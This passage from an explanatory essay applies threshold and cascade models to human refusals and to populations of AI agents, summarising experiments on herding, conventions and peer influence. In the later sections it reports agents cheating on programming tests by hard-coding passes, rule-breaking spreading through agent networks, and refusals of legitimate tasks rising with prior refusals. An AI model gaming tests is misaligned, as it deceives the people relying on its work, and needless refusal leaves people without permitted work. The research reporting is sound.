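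Published estimates of tipping points vary accordingly. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2023) reviewed models and studies of how new norms spread through networks. They found an average tipping point of about 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 43 per cent, though some populations never tipped. They think it highly unlikely that anyone will ever use their methods to predict tipping points across different systems.

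Even the average needs careful interpretation. Everall and colleagues counted only cases in which a minority became a majority, so their estimates exclude any group that needed more than half its members to move first. They also defined the tipping point as the share of people who had adopted a norm when adoption was accelerating fastest. The workforce of the railway without a fine has no tipping point, but this method would give one of 46 per cent if applied to its daily figures.

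### Will revolutions go on surprising people?

In *The East European Revolution of 1989* (1991), Kuran argued that the failure to foresee the revolution was unsurprising, because people hide their opinions. In 1995 he argued that more such surprises are inevitable. He made the point to a wide audience during the Arab uprisings in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published on 2 February 2011, nine days before Hosni Mubarak resigned as president of Egypt.

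The arithmetic of surveys strengthens Kuran's case, because near a tipping point a forecaster would struggle even if nobody hid anything. The risk of moving first also strengthens it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives this risk as one reason why shared grievances may not lead to change.

But predicting when a refusal will happen is different from judging how easily it could, which depends on the distance between the present level of refusal and the tipping point. When the drivers' average threshold is 30 per cent, 4.4 per cent of them refuse, and another 9 per cent would be enough to set off a full refusal. When the average is 60 per cent, hardly anyone refuses, and about another 66 per cent would have to do so to reach the tipping point. Both workforces look quiet, but a forecaster with a good survey could say that the first is in much greater danger of a full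 refusal, without knowing which week it would start.

Kuran's own measure of revolutionary potential is a judgement of this kind, so he accepts that fragility exists and differs between societies. The disagreement is about whether anyone can measure it in time. The laboratory results do not settle this, because Andreoni and colleagues told every participant how preferences would shift, which removed the hidden opinion that Kuran blames for the surprises. He is probably right about police states, where answering a pollster honestly may be dangerous. His argument is weaker for a workforce that can answer anonymously, especially if the employer has many similar depots and has seen refusals at some of them.

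Similar groups also make it possible to check the forecasts. Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance of falling to an uprising each year. An analyst who predicts every year that it will survive will be right 95 per cent of the time, but has about a 40 per cent chance of being wrong within ten years. One revolution can't show whether 5 per cent was a good estimate. A railway that gives each of 200 depots a 5 per cent chance of a mass refusal this year can check that estimate by counting whether about ten have one.

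It would have to keep the ratings private for the count to mean much. The poll in the experiment was only a measurement, yet it moved five groups out of six, and a published forecast could have the same effect. If drivers read that most of their colleagues would refuse once a fifth had done so, some would refuse without waiting. If managers read it first, they might withdraw the roster, and the forecast would never be tested.

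## AI agents as a population whose thresholds can be measured

A forecaster can ask a train driver only once or twice how many refusals it would take for him to join in, and he may not answer honestly. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times, with a different number of refusals each time, and unless somebody gives it a memory, no answer affects the next. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used this to measure how AI agents respond to one another and to predict the resulting cascades. (An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions.)

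The agents were copies of one small model, Mistral 7B, acting as users of a social network. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise engagement, a political post, and a statement that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. The agent then answered yes or no to reposting it. The four posts called, respectively, for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and a universal right to own a gun.

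Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k and recorded the share of yeses, f(m, k), with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. They covered 147 different numbers of contacts, from 1 to 155. This took about two million queries per post, far more than any survey of a workforce could ask.

### Turning repeated decisions into a threshold

The share of yeses is not yet a threshold distribution, because an agent in a network gets several chances to repost. It decides when its first contact reposts and again each time the number rises, and it cannot take a repost back. By the time m contacts have reposted, the agent has too unless it said no every time:

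F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × ... × [1 − f(m, k)].

The table works through this formula with invented figures.

| Contacts who have reposted | Chance of a yes when asked | Chance of having reposted by now | Agents with this hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 75% | 91% | 27% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 9% |

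Baumann and Starnini prove that the process is equivalent to one in which each agent draws a threshold from the last column at the start, keeps it, and acts once enough of its contacts have acted. Granovetter's model therefore describes the agents exactly, though they have thresholds only in the sense of this equivalence.

Under this rule, an agent with a 5 per cent chance of saying yes at each of ten levels has a 40 per cent chance of having reposted by the tenth, if each answer is independent of the earlier ones. An agent that remembered its earlier answers might stick to its first no, and the formula would then overstate how far a cascade would spread.

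### Neither a fixed share nor a fixed number

These agents responded to neither the share of their contacts who had acted nor the number, whereas people in most threshold models respond to one or the other. With 2 of 10 contacts reposting, an agent said yes at most 1 per cent of the time. With 20 of 100, the same share, it said yes between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to say yes once 28 to 34 per cent of them, or about six or seven accounts, had reposted. The share fell to 18 to 29 per cent for an agent with 50 contacts, and to 8 to 12 per cent, or 12 to 18 accounts, for one with 152. The number of reposting contacts needed rises much more slowly than the total number of contacts. Well-connected agents are easier to persuade than they would be if every agent needed the same share of its contacts to repost, so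 having many contacts protects a network from cascades less than it does in Watts's model.

The content of the message mattered most to agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had reposted the message, the agent reposted it 82 per cent of the time if it was about guns and at most 23 per cent of the time if it was any of the other messages.

### Predictions against full simulations

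Baumann and Starnini fed the measured responses into an existing theory of cascades on networks. They then ran full simulations in which 1,000 agents queried the model at every decision. The table gives each post's predicted tipping point, the share of agents that must repost it at the start for it to reach at least half the network. In the network with hubs, most agents have three to five contacts and a few have dozens.

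| Post | Two contacts on average | Five contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | above 30%, if any | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the full simulations with five contacts on average, the tipping points ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent, close to the predicted 5.8 to 21.1. In networks with hubs, they ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent, slightly above the predictions. Two posts spread a little earlier than predicted from their measured responses. The gun post's tipping point was low in the sparsest network because that post nearly meets Watts's condition, under which a single refuser, or here a single reposting agent, can set off a large cascade.

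This agreement is less impressive given that the simulated agents knew only the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the response to exactly those three things. The more useful finding is that the predictions were poor when the measurement left out one of the three.

### Why an average response gives the wrong answer

Using one average curve for all agents takes fewer measurements than testing every combination, but it can underestimate the seed needed for a large cascade. Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over every number of contacts that occurred in a network, giving each number equal weight however many agents had it. In the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts made up 11 per cent of the population but 94 per cent of the average. Those agents act when a smaller share of their contacts has acted, so the average curve made the population look too easy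 to persuade. It predicted that a seed of 1 per cent or less would set off a large cascade, but the seed actually needed was several times larger.

Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the typical error but did not remove it. A fixed correction would not work either, because the error can go in either direction. For the gun post in the sparsest network, the average was too low for agents with few contacts, and using it failed to predict a cascade.

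Measuring the response in one large group and applying it to everyone was usually even worse. When the researchers treated the response of an agent with 155 contacts as depending on the share of contacts involved, every post spread throughout every network from the smallest seed, but hardly anything spread when they treated it as depending on the number. A company that tested its agents in one big shared channel and then deployed them in small teams could make the same mistake.

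Errors matter most near the tipping point because each wrongly predicted repost leads to others. Suppose a flawed measurement directly adds 1 percentage point of reposting agents, and each extra one leads on average to g more. The total error is then about

1 + g + g² + ... = 1/(1 − g)

percentage points. That is 2 points when g is 0.5 and 10 points when it is 0.9. At the tipping point g reaches 1 and the approximation breaks down, because the real cascade and the predicted one may end at entirely different levels.

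These results come from one model, one set of instructions and four posts. The agents had no memory and almost no individual character, and they did not know who had reposted or why. The instruction to maximise engagement gave them a reason to follow the crowd. Researchers would also need to measure the effect of each extra thing that agents can see or remember, and there would soon be too many combinations to manage.

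### What happens when everyone is a copy

Suppose ten copies of a model can all see one another's refusals, and each always refuses after seeing three and never before. One or two planted refusers then have no effect, while three make every copy refuse. Larger human groups are usually more predictable because they represent the population better. Adding copies does not make the group more representative, since every copy has the same threshold, but for the same reason a forecaster needs to test only one.

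Some models shift almost in a single step as more of their peers give wrong answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent answered questions after hearing from five peers. Most models' accuracy held up when one or two peers were wrong but collapsed when three were.

Randomness in the answers spreads the thresholds out. Suppose ten copies respond to refusals as in the table of invented figures, and an experimenter makes one of them refuse. There is a 39 per cent chance that no other copy follows and a 55 per cent chance that all ten refuse. The outcome is still nearly all or nothing, but which of the two occurs is now random. Testing one copy once would reveal little, so the forecaster would have to test it many times to learn the probabilities.

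Copies of the same model sometimes choose differently in practice. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of agents that all ran on the same model, then had them play a coordination game. Each of eight agents could take a guaranteed reward or join a hunt that paid only if at least six took part. In one game, four joined and the hunt failed. Two agents whose reasoning the researchers quote then chose the guaranteed reward because they could not count on enough others to join, treating the other agents as strangers even though all eight were copies.

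Copies can also come to behave differently as they accumulate different histories. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed earlier refusals in a model's record and then gave it legitimate tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of these tasks with no earlier refusals in its record, 0.9 per cent after one and 14.8 per cent after twenty. One of the Qwen models hardly changed. If an agent's own refusals make it more likely to refuse again, its threshold changes over time, whereas Granovetter's model requires it to stay constant.

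Most large deployments will probably mix several models, so the agents' thresholds would cluster at a few values. Suppose 30 per cent of agents run on a model that refuses unprompted, 30 per cent on one with a threshold of 25 per cent, and 40 per cent on one with a threshold of 55 per cent. The first group's refusal triggers the second, and together they trigger the third, so every agent refuses. If an update raises the second model's threshold to 35 per cent, only the first group refuses. Granovetter got a similar collapse by replacing one person in a hundred, but here one company's update changes 30 per cent of the population at once.

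### Thirteen models and 48 songs

Baumann and Starnini could predict outcomes partly because their agents faced a single yes-or-no choice. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied a choice among many options, where early luck can matter more. They adapted Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants listened to 48 unknown songs and could download them. Some could see how often earlier participants in their own group, or "world", had downloaded each song. The eight worlds of each kind started with no downloads and ran separately, so the researchers could see whether the same songs succeeded every time.

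Hashemi and colleagues repeated this with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, which the agents knew only by their titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four songs to read and recommended as many of them as it liked. For each model, one world of 1,440 agents saw no counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents each saw counts beside songs in random order, and another eight of the same size saw the songs ranked by popularity. The 168,480 agents had varied ages, nationalities and musical tastes.

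Seeing the counts changed the results for every model. The researchers measured how much each world's recommendations differed from those of agents who saw no counts. On average, the difference was about nine times as large as among Music Lab's human participants when songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were ranked.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were less susceptible to herding. With random order, the other models departed from independent judgment 2.4 times as far as reasoning models did, and with ranking, 3.2 times as far. The other models' results also varied nearly twice as much from world to world. More capable models generally herded less, so the newest ones may herd less than any in the study, although Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks and social pressure could offset this.

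For some models, agents' independent tastes barely predicted what became popular. When songs were ranked, independent taste had a correlation of 0.12 with popularity for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and so accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the variation. The choices of the first 30 agents in each world had a correlation of 0.998 with those of all later agents. For GPT-5, a reasoning model, independent taste had a correlation of 0.82 with popularity. Even so, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor for all 13 models when songs were ranked.

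People tended to correct earlier errors: in 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds with visible counts, later downloads matched independent taste more closely than earlier ones had. Among the language models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when songs were ranked. A longer run might still have corrected the models' errors.

The comparison with people is only rough. Music Lab's participants listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations, and nobody has run the agents' version with people. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model did the same task.

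### Minorities that overturn a convention

Naming experiments in human groups found a tipping point near a quarter of the group, and similar experiments have been run with AI agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name. The groups settled on a shared name without central direction, and a committed minority that always used another name could overturn it. How large the minority had to be depended on the model and on which name was already established.

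Groups sometimes favoured particular names even when individual agents did not, so testing a single agent would not have revealed which conventions were hardest to change. Baumann and Starnini also cite later work in which far fewer committed agents were enough when they held the best-connected positions in a network.

### Would a refusal spread in the same way?

There seems to be no published experiment in which one agent's refusal of a task leads others to refuse, and their refusals lead to more. The studies above measured reposting, recommending and naming, so applying their results to refusal is an inference.

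The nearest test, in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), involved declining to cheat. The researchers gave 420 teams of three agents programming tasks that could not be completed honestly, because one automatic test contradicted the instructions. They also controlled a fourth team member, which said it had cheated to pass the test, said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or said nothing. Across seven models, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated when this member said nothing, 66.2 per cent when it said it had cheated and 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the problem.

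DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for most of the change in refusals. Among its agents, 22 per cent declined to cheat when the fourth member was silent, and 55 per cent did when that member had declined first. In a threshold model, about a fifth of them would be instigators, and another third would need to see one refusal before refusing. Two Claude models never cheated, whatever the fourth member said. GPT-5.6 Sol agents always cheated, but this shows nothing about how they respond to peers, because they never read the fourth member's message. Most had already written the cheat into their code before it arrived.

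A cascade would also have needed agents to tell one another what they had done. Their instructions forbade them to discuss their tasks, and only 60 of 1,260 posted anything. Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence of influence among the agents they did not control. In a team of ten DeepSeek agents, the chance that at least one would decline unprompted is about 91 per cent, but the others could not follow because they would not see the refusal.

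Rule-breaking appears to spread through larger groups. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports an experiment by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds in networks of 256 agents. Warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread. This suggests objections can influence other agents, although objecting to another agent's shortcut differs from refusing an order.

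A refusal can pass from one part of an AI system to another. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool declined to return results for questions it could not answer. In three of the six agents tested, this raised the share of such questions that the agent declined from 24 to 84 per cent. The other three mostly kept answering. The experiment covered only one step, from the tool to the agent, so it does not show whether the agent's refusal would lead others to refuse.

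Findings about people may be a poor guide to AI agents. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, one dissenting ally cut the rate at which people went along with a wrong majority from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) repeated the test with 12 language models and found no such drop. The average rate was 13.3 per cent without an ally and 14.1 with one, although the largest models conformed slightly less. Dissenters like Milgram's defiant teachers might therefore have much less effect on a group of agents.

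Training may also leave peers little influence over whether an agent refuses. Zarov and colleagues asked agents to approve a falsified safety report, and at least 99 per cent of those in the engineers' roles refused at every stage of training they tested. In another scenario, agents under the researchers' control pressed the rest to join a cyberattack, and none joined. These system-wide refusals look more like the effect of a shared cause than a cascade, since all the agents ran on the same model and nearly all refused.

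Researchers could use Baumann and Starnini's method to measure thresholds for refusal by telling an agent that m of its k colleagues had declined a task and then giving it the same task. They would have to change one rule, the one for handling non-answers. When the model declined to take a position on a post, Baumann and Starnini asked again, and after five such replies in a row they chose yes or no at random. In a study of refusal, those replies might be the behaviour that researchers want to count.
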